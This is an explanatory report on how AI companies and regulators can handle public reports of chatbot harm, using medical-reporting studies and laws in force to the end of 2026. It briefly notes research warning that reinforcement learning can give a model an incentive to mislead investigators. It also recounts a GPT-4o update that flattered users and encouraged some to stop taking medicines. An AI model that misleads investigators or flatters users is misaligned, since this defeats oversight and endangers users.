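> You were right that our test was too short. Tomas, who had not worked on your case before, repeated your whole conversation 50 times, including the hour before your question. Fennel left out the warning 29 times. We have withdrawn our decision of 12 April, and our engineers are now working on a fix. We will tell you by 10 June when we expect to release it.

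## Turning reports into action, and who can demand an answer

Each message on the woman's case page described work that someone had done. A company that skips that work can tell her only that it received her report.

### From a report to a decision

Staff first rank each report by how badly the fault could hurt someone and how soon it could happen again. Her report belongs near the top because the chatbot may be giving the same advice to other people on warfarin that day, while a complaint that it got the year of a film wrong can wait.

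They then merge duplicates, which can hide separate faults. Suppose a man with kidney disease also reports that the chatbot recommended ibuprofen, which can damage weak kidneys. Software might merge the two reports because both concern ibuprofen. But the chatbot ignored the warfarin the woman had mentioned, whereas it failed to ask the man about kidney disease, which he hadn't mentioned. If engineers fix only the first fault and close both cases, people with kidney disease will keep getting the same advice. Staff should link similar reports without deleting any, so that they can separate them later.

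An investigator reproduces the fault and then changes one detail at a time to find the cause. A hospital investigator could also interview the nurse involved, but a chatbot's explanation of its own mistake is poor evidence. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, can give it an incentive to mislead investigators, and that there is no reliable way to minimise this problem. Wei and Heim found no agreed methods for investigating AI incidents.

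Aggregation means combining many reports about one system to find patterns that no single report can show. The woman's and the man's reports describe different faults, but combined with fifty others, they might show that the chatbot routinely recommends medicines without checking whether they are safe for the user.

Someone then has to decide how to respond to the reports. It helps to set the rules for that decision before they arrive, because a company that has just released a new model will be tempted to wait for more evidence.

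| What staff have found | A reasonable decision |
|---|---|
| One report of serious harm, and they can reproduce the fault | Block or fix the answer now, and look for other people who received it |
| One report of serious harm, but they can't reproduce the fault | Keep the case open and search for similar conversations |
| Many reports of a minor fault | Fix it in the next version |
| A sharp rise in reports after a release | Test the new version against the old one, and go back if the new one is worse |

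### When too many reports arrive

Most reports describe little or no harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Reports of near misses are useful, so channels should accept them, but staff still have to find the few urgent cases among all the reports.

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend that governments at first require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events and leave the rest voluntary. They argue that broad criteria overwhelm agencies with low-priority reports. This approach suits a regulator receiving reports from companies, but it suits a public channel less well because many users can't judge how serious a fault is.

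A company can use software to sort reports instead. Suppose it receives 10,000 a month, of which 100 describe serious harm. The software flags 95 of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900.

| | Without sorting | With sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that staff read | 10,000 | 590 |
| Time, at ten minutes each | 1,667 hours | 98 hours |
| Serious reports that nobody reads | 0 | 5 |

The saving is large, but those five reports matter because software that learns from past reports is most likely to miss harms that few people have reported before. Checking a random sample of the rejected reports won't help much. If staff read 200 of the 9,410, they have only about a 10% chance of finding any of the five.

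A better safeguard is to ask on the form whether anyone was hurt and have a person read every report where the answer is yes. Some people will exaggerate to have their reports read sooner, but reading each of those takes the company ten minutes. Telling people how staff classified their reports is another check.

Grouping similar reports by software has the same weakness. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied comments that doctors at a large US hospital system made about an AI scribe. The data covered 50,123 appointments with 470 doctors, but only 55 of the doctors had written comments, 467 in all. On the first attempt, the software left 148 comments ungrouped as noise, although they clearly included safety problems. The researchers then removed 77 comments unrelated to safety and ran the software again, which gave clearer groups.

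The largest group of comments, 72 in all, was about errors in medicines, such as wrong doses. The next largest, 67, was about sleep medicine and seems to come mainly from one specialist. Dai and colleagues could not tell whether the scribe was worse at sleep medicine or that specialist was more willing to comment. A hospital that ranked problems by the number of comments could spend its time on the concerns of its most persistent reporter.

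The hospital could read every comment but count each doctor only once when judging how widespread a problem is. Limiting how many comments one person can send would be a poor solution, because the most active doctor wrote 151 of the 467 comments, and a limit of ten would have discarded 141 of that doctor's comments.

It is harder to count how many people are complaining when someone wants to deceive the channel. Groups already organise mass bad reviews online, and one person with a chatbot can now produce hundreds of complaints in different words, so varied wording no longer suggests many complainants. A dangerous new release would also produce a sudden burst of similar reports, so checking them against the company's own records and testing the alleged fault is safer than ignoring every burst. An outside channel has no such records and may need to ask for a signed transcript or a contact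 address, which some honest reporters won't want to give.

### What many reports can show

The woman's transcript is unusually good evidence because anyone who reads it can see that the warning is missing. But it doesn't show how often the chatbot makes this mistake. It also doesn't prove that ibuprofen caused her bleed, since people on warfarin sometimes bleed without taking anything else.

Some harms don't show up in a single case. If a bank's software refuses a loan to a Black applicant with healthy finances, she can't tell from the refusal alone whether the software treats Black applicants unfairly. She would need to know how it treated other applicants.

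*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, which Jessica Dai and three colleagues published in June 2025 and revised a year later, proposes a system for such cases. It has three components:

- People affected by one particular AI system report their experiences with it.
- The operator combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves.
- Certain findings lead the operator to act, for example by withdrawing a new version.

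Existing channels usually lack at least one of these three components. The AI Incident Database collects separate events involving many systems, so its records can't describe one chatbot's behaviour in detail. Security bug bounties cover particular systems, but companies use them to fix one flaw at a time. Dai and colleagues knew of no public system for AI in mainstream use that had all three.

The closest examples come from outsiders who gathered their own data. In 2020 and 2021 the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. The study found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible and that people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether the study had led it to change its recommendations. FairFare, a similar project on ride-hailing drivers' pay,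 helped drivers organise and influenced legislation.

### A test for harmed groups

A company that combines reports can check whether its product harms some groups more than others. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare a group's share of the reports with its share of the people who use the system. Their test flags the group if

share of reports > β × share of users

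where β is how over-represented the group must be before the operator takes notice.

Suppose a fifth of a chatbot's users are over 65, and the company sets β at 1.75. It wants to know whether older users send more than 35% of the reports (1.75 × 20%). One version of the test works like a series of bets that they do. The score starts at 1. Each report from an older user multiplies it by 1.325, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.825. If older users sent exactly 35% of reports, the gains and losses would cancel out on average.

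The alarm goes off when the score reaches the number of groups under test divided by the chance of a false alarm that the company will accept. With ten groups and a 10% chance, that is 10/0.1, or 100. After 50 reports, the score could look like this:

| Reports from older users, out of 50 | Share | Score | Over 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 0.87 | No |
| 25 | 50% | 9.3 | No |
| 30 | 60% | 99 | No |
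| 31 | 62% | 159 | Yes |

The company can check the score after every report without raising the chance of a false alarm above 10%, so it doesn't have to wait for an annual review. The full method changes the size of the bets as reports come in, while this example keeps them fixed.

An alarm shows that older users send a disproportionate share of reports, but they may just be more likely to report harm. The company therefore has to assume a limit on how much more likely they are. If older users send at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average user, they suffer harm at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as often. If they could send twice as many reports per harm, the result falls to 1.75/2 = 0.875, and the alarm no longer shows that they suffer more harm than average.

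Dai and colleagues tried the method on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. With β between 2 and 3, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 to 80 reports, received by late March or early April 2021. Doctors had already suspected a link with myocarditis, so the method still relied on people to choose which harm to test for.

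The test had more difficulty with mortgage refusals. In simulations of how rejected applicants might report, it needed on average 403 to 638 reports to flag a group with β at 1.2, and 4,629 to 16,425 with β at 1.8. It also flags large groups sooner than small ones that are equally harmed. A harm that affects only a few users may never produce enough reports, so a company shouldn't wait for the test to flag a group before investigating a serious injury.

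The test also requires data on which group each reporter belongs to. Collecting it adds questions to the form and makes it harder to keep reporters anonymous. The test requires each group's share of users too, which often only the developer can supply.

### The ChatGPT update that users got withdrawn

Complaints can work without a formal channel. In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users posted examples of the updated model flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medicines. By 29 April, OpenAI had withdrawn the update.

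Dai and colleagues suggest that Twitter aggregated users' complaints. Likes and reposts pushed similar ones to the top of people's feeds, where OpenAI could see that many users had the same problem. The company's own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had given the opposite signal. OpenAI later explained that the update had given more weight to these ratings, which can favour agreeable answers because people often like flattery.

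The case was favourable because the flattery affected nearly everyone, made funny screenshots, and could be ended by restoring the old version. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions after long conversations with ChatGPT. Those accounts reached national magazines, but Dai and colleagues found no comparable public response from OpenAI. They think the difference may be partly that Reddit threads and magazine stories present individual tragedies. Delusions that build up over weeks are also much harder to fix than a bad update.

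Social media can still provide an early warning. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support rose substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Someone monitoring those posts could have spotted the trend almost immediately. But posts can't show how many users rely on ChatGPT for these purposes, and a post about a missing warfarin warning is unlikely to go viral.

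### Who should run the channel

The developer, an outside body or an organisation that uses the system could run a reporting channel, and each can do something the others can't.

| Operator | What it knows | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, such as OpenAI | Versions, conversations and numbers of users | Change or withdraw the product | It can ignore or hide what it finds |
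| An organisation that uses it, such as a hospital with an AI scribe | How its own staff use the product and what happens afterwards | Warn staff, restrict use and press the developer | It sees only its own cases |
| An outside body, such as a regulator or charity | What reporters tell it, perhaps about many companies | Publish findings, and sue or impose penalties if it has the power | It can't see inside the product, and its funding may end |

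People tend to complain to whoever is closest. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. An outside body that waits for reports will miss most complaints unless companies pass them on.

It could at least make reporting simple. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then sends each one to the right agency. With FLARE-AI, the reporter has to choose the recipients.

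Copying NASA's aviation reporting system has proved difficult. When the US railway regulator set up a similar one, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. AI companies compete fiercely and already keep much about their models secret, so they may be no more willing to join one than the railways were.

### Answering each person or looking for patterns

Two American systems show what an outside body can do with reports from the public. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint to the bank or other firm concerned, which has to respond. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of illness after vaccination, and health agencies check whether any illness appears more often than expected.

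Wei and Heim describe reporting systems by seven design choices, which show how the two differ. The last column shows how a chatbot company could combine them.

| Design choice | Consumer finance complaints | VAERS | A chatbot company's channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make a firm answer for a customer's problem | Learn about side effects | Learn about faults |
| Who reports, and to whom | Customers, to the bureau and then the firm | Patients, health workers and manufacturers, to health agencies | Users and others affected, to the company |
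| Type of incident | Mainly breaches of people's rights and financial loss | Safety | Safety, rights and security, with different teams for each |
| How far the risk has gone | Usually a problem that has already happened | Illness after vaccination | Flaws, near misses and harm |
| Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary for customers, while firms must respond | Voluntary for patients, compulsory for manufacturers | Voluntary |
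| Who knows the reporter's identity | The bureau and the firm | The agencies, but not the public | A few staff, or nobody if she prefers |
| What happens afterwards | The firm responds | Agencies look for patterns and investigate | Staff do both |

Each system leaves a gap. A bank can settle a thousand complaints about the same unfair fee one by one and keep charging it. Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or new law that had resulted from patterns in the complaints, although the bureau has said it uses complaints in its supervision and enforcement. A patient who reports to VAERS may help reveal a side effect but never learn whether the vaccine caused her own illness. If the woman with the stomach bleed got no more than that, she would have little reason to report again.

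Researchers have found troubling patterns in the finance complaints, so the same reports can serve both purposes if someone is assigned to look for patterns. Combining learning with punishment is harder. Wei and Heim found that few systems attempt both, because fear of a fine deters reports. This is a reason to have the developer run the channel for learning and a separate regulator hear complaints about the developer.

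### Why developers may avoid reporting

A developer that finds a serious fault can fix it quietly, or report it and risk lawsuits, bad publicity and new rules. Gailmard and colleagues recommend protecting companies from penalties if they report promptly and have not been wilfully negligent. In return for reporting, companies would also get access to combined data from the rest of the industry.

Companies in other industries have taken advantage of gaps in disclosure rules. US carmakers exploited unclear rules on which safety documents they had to hand over. During investigations they gave confusing answers and denied that defects affected safety, and one company later recalled cars for a defect it had denied. Some US states excused companies from reporting stolen data if it was encrypted, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the encryption key was also stolen. In states that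 closed this loophole, consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to research that Wei and Heim cite.

A duty to report can also discourage a company from investigating, because it may have nothing it must report if it never checks whether a chatbot's advice caused a bleed. Wei and Heim note that firms that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. Reports from the public make it harder for a company to leave harm undocumented, because the person harmed has her own record, but only if some authority will accept it.

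### What the law offered at the end of 2026

When Wei and Heim surveyed the law in July 2025, only China and the European Union had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

California's SB 53, which requires an anonymous channel for AI workers, also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and the public to report "critical safety incidents". Developers of the most powerful models must report such an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. It covers, for example, a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It almost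 certainly doesn't cover bad advice about painkillers, even if the advice puts someone in hospital.

New York's RAISE Act will open a similar route on 1 January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report. Matias and Zhang criticise the Act for selecting models by the money and computing power used to train them. They would also consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it can control. They would extend the duty to report to companies further along the supply chain, because developers often can't see what happens when others run openly available models.

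Article 85 of the EU's AI Act gives the public a wider route. Anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act doesn't promise the person an answer. The woman would also have to connect the bad advice with a breach of the Act, which she could hardly do without seeing how the company tested its chatbot.

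Her report to the company could still have an effect in the EU. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents, including serious harm to health. If the company concluded that its chatbot had led to her bleed, it might have to report her case, though it wouldn't have to tell her that it had.

Three members of the US House of Representatives introduced H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, in 2026. The Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross, the bill's lead sponsor, describes it as a voluntary programme through which AI developers can disclose vulnerabilities. A replacement text dated 20 June, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), is broader than that description. It doesn't limit who may report, and its definition of a flaw doesn't require malice or actual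 harm, so it would cover the ibuprofen answer.

Under the text, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would set up a national database of flaws or adapt an existing one. For incidents, NIST would only consider a voluntary process and assess whether tracking them would be worth the cost. Nobody would have to fix a reported flaw or answer the person who reported it.

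Other federal plans are mainly for companies and agencies. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a centre for sharing information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, such as power and transport. A member of the public would have no obvious reason to contact it.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI go furthest in requiring companies to answer users. Companies that offer these services to the public must provide a convenient way to complain, publish how long they take to respond, handle complaints promptly and tell users the outcome.

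| Law or bill | Whom it mainly serves | Would it take the ibuprofen report? | Must anyone answer her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state and developers, with a narrow route for the public | Almost certainly not | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | Almost certainly not | No |
| EU AI Act, complaints | The public | Only as a complaint that someone broke the Act | No |
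| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Regulators | Only through the developer | No |
| H.R. 9333 | Developers and researchers | Yes, as a flaw | No |
| China's 2023 rules | Users | Yes, if she used a service covered by the rules | Yes, the company |

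## What the number of reports shows and what it misses

A company can answer every complaint within a day and still hear about only a small share of the harms its product causes. The company can't tell this from the number of reports, because that number goes up both when the product harms more people and when people become more willing to report, which is what a good channel should achieve.

### Why a rising count is ambiguous

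A rough formula for the number of reports is

reports = users × incidents per user × share of incidents that people report

A more dangerous model raises the second factor. An easier form, a reputation for answering reports, or a week of news stories about chatbots and painkillers raises the third. New customers raise the first, but the company can correct for that by counting reports per million users. It can't easily separate the other two, because it sees only the result of multiplying them.

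Suppose two chatbots have a million users each.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the first year | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that people report | 40% | 4% |
| Reports | 400 | 400 |
| Incidents in the second year | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Share that people report | 60% | 4% |
| Reports | 600 | 600 |

A and B received the same number of reports as each other in both years, although B causes at least ten times as many incidents. A's count rose because its users came to trust the reporting channel, while B's rose because a new version was worse. A regulator that rewarded falling counts would give B's maker a reason to hide its reporting form.

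The number of reports can grow for reasons that have little to do with harm. English acute hospitals sent the national reporting system 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005 and 1,093,091 in 2013 (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015, *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*). Hospitals were joining a new system and their staff were learning to use it, and care can't have become that much more dangerous over the same period.

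### What hospitals find in patients' records

Hospitals can check what their reports miss because staff write notes about every patient, whether or not anyone files a report. *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents* (Sari, Sheldon and colleagues, 2007) compared patient notes with incident reports for 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital in early 2004. Nurses screened the notes for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre, and doctors read the 448 records that had at least one.

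The two sources together contained 324 incidents. The record review found 303 of them and the reports 54. Patients came to harm in 110 admissions, and the reporting system picked up only six of those.

The reports also distorted the picture of what was going wrong. Staff reported 29 of the 52 falls, but only 7 of the 24 drug problems and none of the 85 unplanned readmissions. Falls therefore made up more than half of the reports but only about a sixth of the incidents. A manager who set priorities by counting reports would have focused mostly on falls.

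American researchers got an even lower figure with the Global Trigger Tool, a list of clues that reviewers look for in patient records. If a patient received an antidote, for example, they check whether a drug harmed her. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) tested the tool on 795 records from three large hospitals with well-established safety programmes. The tool found 354 adverse events (injuries from medical care). An automated search of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded four. None of the four involved a death or required life-saving treatment, according to a breakdown in American Medical News (2011).

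Few of the adverse events that hospital staff don't report appear in patients' complaints. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, took 498 adverse events from records at 14 Dutch hospitals and looked for them in staff reports, patients' complaints and legal claims. They found only 18, 10 of them in staff reports.

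The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services made a similar check on patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. Its 2012 report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that 14% of harm reached hospitals' reporting systems.

| Study | Where reviewers looked | What they were counting | Share in staff reports |
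|---|---|---|---|
| Sari and colleagues | One English hospital | All incidents | 17% |
| Sari and colleagues | The same hospital | Admissions with harm | 5% |
| Classen and colleagues | Three US hospitals | Adverse events | 1% |
| Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues | 14 Dutch hospitals | Adverse events | 2% |
| HHS OIG, 2012 | US hospitals with Medicare patients | Harm events | 14% |

Part of the gap comes from disagreement about what to report. According to HealthExec's *OIG: Only 14% of patient harm events are reported*, staff in the 2012 study did not consider 61% of the events reportable, and another 25% were of a kind they commonly reported but did not report that time. They reported the remaining 14%, which is 36% of the events they considered reportable. Sari and colleagues found a similar figure, 39%, for the kinds of incident that the English hospital always expected staff to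 report.

So staff seem to report more than a third of what they think they should. That is better than 5% or 14%, but it doesn't help patients whose injuries nobody thinks of reporting. If chatbot users are similar, a company could get more reports by explaining that dangerous advice counts as a harm than by shortening its reporting form.

Hospitals captured a larger share of harm in a more recent check, but staff may not have become more willing to report it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, examined harm to Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals captured 94 of 266 harm events (35%) and missed 49%, while the rest were unclear. Hospitals found 54% of the captured events by reviewing medical records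 and 40% by monitoring patients in real time. The rise from 14% may therefore have come from hospitals looking for harm themselves.

### Whether hospitals that report more are safer

*Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) compared English hospitals during their first 18 months in the national reporting system. Hospitals with higher reporting rates had better results on safety culture in a staff survey and better ratings for managing risk. Falls made up a smaller share of their reports, which suggests that staff were reporting a wider range of problems. Reporting rates had no apparent link with death rates, though hospitals that report more might be expected to have fewer deaths if reporting helps them learn.

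Howell and colleagues repeated the comparison using reports from 2011, when hospitals were reporting far more. They measured correlation on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

| What they compared with a hospital's reporting rate | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Death rate, adjusted for how ill patients were | −0.01 |
| Patients' ratings of their care | 0.09 |
| Staff say the hospital encourages reporting | 0.26 |
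| Staff say they hear about changes made after reports | 0.20 |
| Staff say the hospital treats reports confidentially | 0.17 |
| Staff say the hospital punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 |

The first two are indistinguishable from zero. The other four are statistically significant but weak, and a survey can't show whether encouragement led to the reports. Howell and colleagues advise against using reporting rates to judge how safe a hospital is. They also suggest that hospitals with more reports faced fewer legal claims, but that correlation was not significant in their tables.

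Reporting may still be useful despite the lack of a link with death rates. Ready reporting may prevent some deaths, but hospitals with more accidents also have more to report, and the two effects could cancel out. Death rates are also a crude measure of safety, because many patients die of their illness however good their care is.

A very low count is easier to interpret. England's general practices reported 8,383 incidents between October 2016 and September 2017, about one per practice, according to *Is the future of general practice safe for patients?* Almost every practice must have had more than one error or near miss in that year. If a chatbot has ten million users and its maker receives a dozen reports of harm a year, the maker should likewise suspect a problem with the reporting channel before concluding that the chatbot is safe.

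### Estimating coverage from two sources

Coverage is the share of all incidents in a population that are reported to the channel. To calculate it, a company needs to know the total number of incidents, including unreported ones. It can estimate that total by comparing two incomplete lists of incidents, a method called capture-recapture.

Suppose a channel receives reports of 400 different harms in a year. A survey of the same users finds 250 harms, and 20 of those are also among the 400. The channel therefore knew about 20 of the survey's 250 harms, or 8%. If the survey found a fair cross-section of all harms, the channel should have received about 8% of the total as well, and 400 is 8% of 5,000. The general formula is

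N = n1 × n2 / m = 400 × 250 / 20 = 5,000

where N is the estimated total, n1 is the number of harms in the first source, n2 is the number in the second, and m is the number in both. The two lists contain only 630 different harms between them, so about 4,370 are on neither.

The estimate is rough because it depends on an overlap of only 20. Even if the survey is a random sample of harms, the 95% confidence interval for coverage runs from about 5% to 12%, which puts the total between about 3,300 and 7,600 harms.

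Applying the same formula to the English record review, with 303 incidents in the notes, 54 in the reports and 33 in both, gives a total of about 496 incidents and overall coverage of 11%. Coverage differed widely by type of incident. It was 52% for falls and about 11% for drug problems, although the drug figure depends on just two incidents that appeared in both sources. In France, *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* estimated that the national drug-safety database held 6.1% of kidney injuries caused by drugs, while the researchers' own group of patients included 75%.

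Low coverage is a bigger problem for measuring harm than for discovering it. *Incident reporting and patient safety*, an editorial about the study by Sari and colleagues, argued that the value of a reporting system depends on its purpose. If each person harmed has an 8% chance of reporting, a fault that harms 100 people will almost certainly produce at least one report, while a fault that harms ten people has only a 57% chance. The company could learn about most of its common faults but would badly underestimate how many people those faults had hurt.

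### When the estimate is wrong

Both sources have to cover the same users, the same period and the same kinds of harm. Staff also have to recognise when two accounts describe the same event. The hardest condition to meet is independence, which means a reported harm must be no more likely than an unreported one to appear in the survey.

Suppose people who report are twice as likely to answer the survey as people who don't. The survey found 20 of the 400 reported harms, or 5%, so it would find only 2.5% of the unreported ones. The 230 unreported harms in the survey would then represent 9,200. The true total would be 9,600, and coverage would be 4% instead of 8%.

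The error can also go the other way. If people who have already reported feel they have done their part and are half as likely to answer, the true total is only 2,700 and coverage is 15%.

| What goes wrong | Estimated total | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| People who report are also keener to answer surveys | Too low | Too high |
| Severe harms are more likely to appear in both sources | Too low | Too high |
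| Some people never realise that AI caused the harm, so neither source can find it | Too low | Too high |
| Staff match accounts of two different events | Too low | Too high |
| Staff miss that two accounts describe the same event | Too high | Too low |
| The two sources tend to find different kinds of harm | Too high | Too low |
| Some survey answers describe events that were not harms | Too high | Too low |

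The formula can be far off when two sources record different kinds of harm. *What can we learn about patient safety from information sources* (Hogan, Olsen and colleagues, 2008) found 484 incidents in an English hospital's clinical incident database and 176 in patients' complaints, with only four in both. The formula would give a total of more than 21,000, but the study's review of 220 patients' notes suggested about 8,800, with a confidence interval from roughly 6,500 to 12,100.

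Patients and staff noticed different things. Communication and consent accounted for 22% of patients' complaints and 7% of staff reports, while drugs and equipment accounted for 2% of complaints and 36% of reports. The complaints and reports would have overlapped little even if everyone had reported everything they noticed.

A company can reduce these errors by estimating each type and severity of harm separately and adding up the estimates, though each estimate then depends on fewer matches. It can also publish a range instead of a single figure, and say whether it expects the estimate to be too high or too low.

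### Where a second source could come from

A user survey is the most obvious way to find harms that reports miss. It should describe specific harms, because many people in the Canadian cybercrime survey recognised that they had been victims only after reading examples. It also needs many respondents. If 5,000 of a million users (one in 200) suffer harm in a year, the company needs about 50,000 answers to find 250 of them. Users who left after a bad experience may be impossible to reach.

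The survey could ask people whether they reported the harm instead of matching their answers to reports. But some people who only tapped a thumbs-down would probably say yes, which would make coverage look too high.

Conversations with an AI are the nearest equivalent of hospital notes. With users' consent, reviewers could search them for clues to harm, as hospital reviewers do with the Global Trigger Tool. One clue would be a recommendation of ibuprofen in a conversation that mentions warfarin. Hospital notes usually record what happened to the patient next, whereas a chat may end with the bad advice. Reviewers would find the answer the woman with the stomach bleed received, but they would learn about the bleed only if she later mentioned it to the AI.

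Reviewing conversations also intrudes on privacy more than a survey does, because strangers would read conversations about people's health, including many in which nothing went wrong. Software could pick out short passages so that reviewers read less, but it would miss harms that left no sign it could detect. People who agree to a review may also use the chatbot differently from those who refuse. For example, someone who asks about an illness she has hidden from her family will probably refuse.

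Court records and complaints to consumer agencies can be used without new access to conversations. They mostly contain serious harms, and a person who sues may well have complained to the company first. That makes the overlap between these records and the company's reports too large, and the estimated total too low. Matching the records to reports also creates a privacy risk, because a named lawsuit could reveal who sent a confidential report.

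Matching requires a way to identify people, which is difficult if a channel accepts anonymous reports. The Dutch researchers had to exclude 1,236 of 10,668 reports and complaints because they were anonymous, did not concern a particular patient, or described an event from the previous year. Some hospitals declined to take part, a few of them because their reporting systems recorded no patient information.

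The researchers also protected the reports they could match. They linked the reports to records by patient number, date of birth and sex, then sent hospital officers questionnaires about the 422 possible matches, so the researchers seldom had to read the reports themselves. An AI company could go further and have an outside body compare the two lists. That body could send back n1, n2 and m, the only numbers the formula needs, and delete everything else.

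### Who is missing from the reports

Coverage can differ between groups of people as much as between types of harm. Suppose the company in the example splits its figures by age.

| | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Harms reported to the channel | 320 | 80 |
| Harms found by the survey | 150 | 100 |
| Harms in both | 16 | 4 |
| Estimated total | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Coverage | 10.7% | 4% |

Older users account for 20% of the reports but an estimated 40% of the harm. An overlap of four is too small to rely on, so the company would need a larger survey before acting on the exact figure. The test for harmed groups also relies on an assumption about how readily older users report, which a good estimate of coverage for each age group could replace.

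In hospitals, what people report depends on their role. Hogan and colleagues describe significant under-reporting by doctors. When doctors report, they tend to report the worst events. Howell and colleagues found that the odds of a report being about a death were three times as high for doctors as for other staff. In the Dutch study, the events that staff reported were on average more preventable than those that patients complained about. Patients may not know which injuries better care could have prevented, and staff may see little point in reporting a complication they consider normal.

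It is harder to find out whether hospitals hear less about harm to particular ethnic groups, because the English national system recorded the patient's ethnicity in only 36% of reports. It recorded the job of the person reporting in only 16%. An AI company could ask for such details in the survey, where people have already agreed to answer questions about themselves, instead of adding questions to its reporting form.

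### What news-based databases can't measure

Public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on published accounts, and journalists are much more likely to cover a death or a celebrity deepfake than a stomach bleed. The number of records therefore depends on what interests journalists and which stories the databases' editors come across.

The date of a record can also mislead, because an incident may be added long after it happened. In September 2026, two of the five newest incidents on the AI Incident Database's front page were about police officers who used licence-plate readers to track women, and one of them cited a news story from October 2022. A chart of new records by month would count that case as an incident from 2026. The two cases may also have been added within a few days of each other because an editor was searching for similar stories, rather than because police officers had started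 misusing the readers more often.

Better classification doesn't remove the bias that comes from voluntary reporting. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to rate the severity of each incident in the database for 13 kinds of harm, but it warns that some sampling bias remains and that any trends are only indicative. The ratings also leave out harms that build up over many events, such as job losses, because no single incident contains them.

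A database built from news stories also can't give a rate of harm, such as injuries per million conversations, because the stories don't include how many conversations went well. Using the overlap between two such databases to estimate their coverage would give too high a figure. Both draw on the same newspapers, so their records would overlap heavily and the estimate would suggest that they had found nearly everything.

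## Measuring response, action and returning reporters

Coverage shows how many harms reach a channel, but not what happens to the reports or whether the people who sent them would report again. The seven measures in the table cover both. To calculate them, staff take every report from one period, such as a month, and follow each for the same length of time. Otherwise a busy month would lower the figures just because staff hadn't had time to answer yet.

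| Measure | Formula | Data needed | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Reports with a receipt within 7 days ÷ all reports | Times of each report and receipt | Send automatic receipts and never read the reports |
| Reasoned outcome | Reports answered with a decision and reasons within 3 months ÷ all reports | Case records and a sample of the answers | Give everyone the same stock reason |
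| Verified change | Reports about a fault that passed a new test after a change ÷ all reports | A link from each report to a fault, with test results | Fix only easy faults, or test with easy questions |
| Returning faults | Faults that came back within 6 months ÷ faults marked as fixed | Saved conversations, run on each new version | Record the return as a new fault |
| Abandoned forms | Forms started but not submitted ÷ forms started | A log of first entries and submissions | Count a start only on the last page |
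| Anonymous reporters who return | Anonymous cases opened after the answer appeared ÷ anonymous cases with an answer | A log of visits by case number | Answer only the people who keep checking |
| Retention | Earlier reporters who reported another incident ÷ earlier reporters who met one | A survey, checked against reports | Survey only people who liked their answer |

### Getting the simple measures right

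A median response time can leave out most of the people who reported. Suppose 100 people report a harm and 30 get a decision, half of them within ten days. The company could advertise a median of ten days, although 70 people are still waiting. If it included them, there would be no median yet, because fewer than half of the cases have been decided. A more honest measure would be the share of all reporters who had a decision within 30, 90 and 180 days.

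Software can count decisions but can't easily judge whether they give real reasons, so someone outside the team has to read a random sample and check whether each one explains what staff found, what they will do and why.

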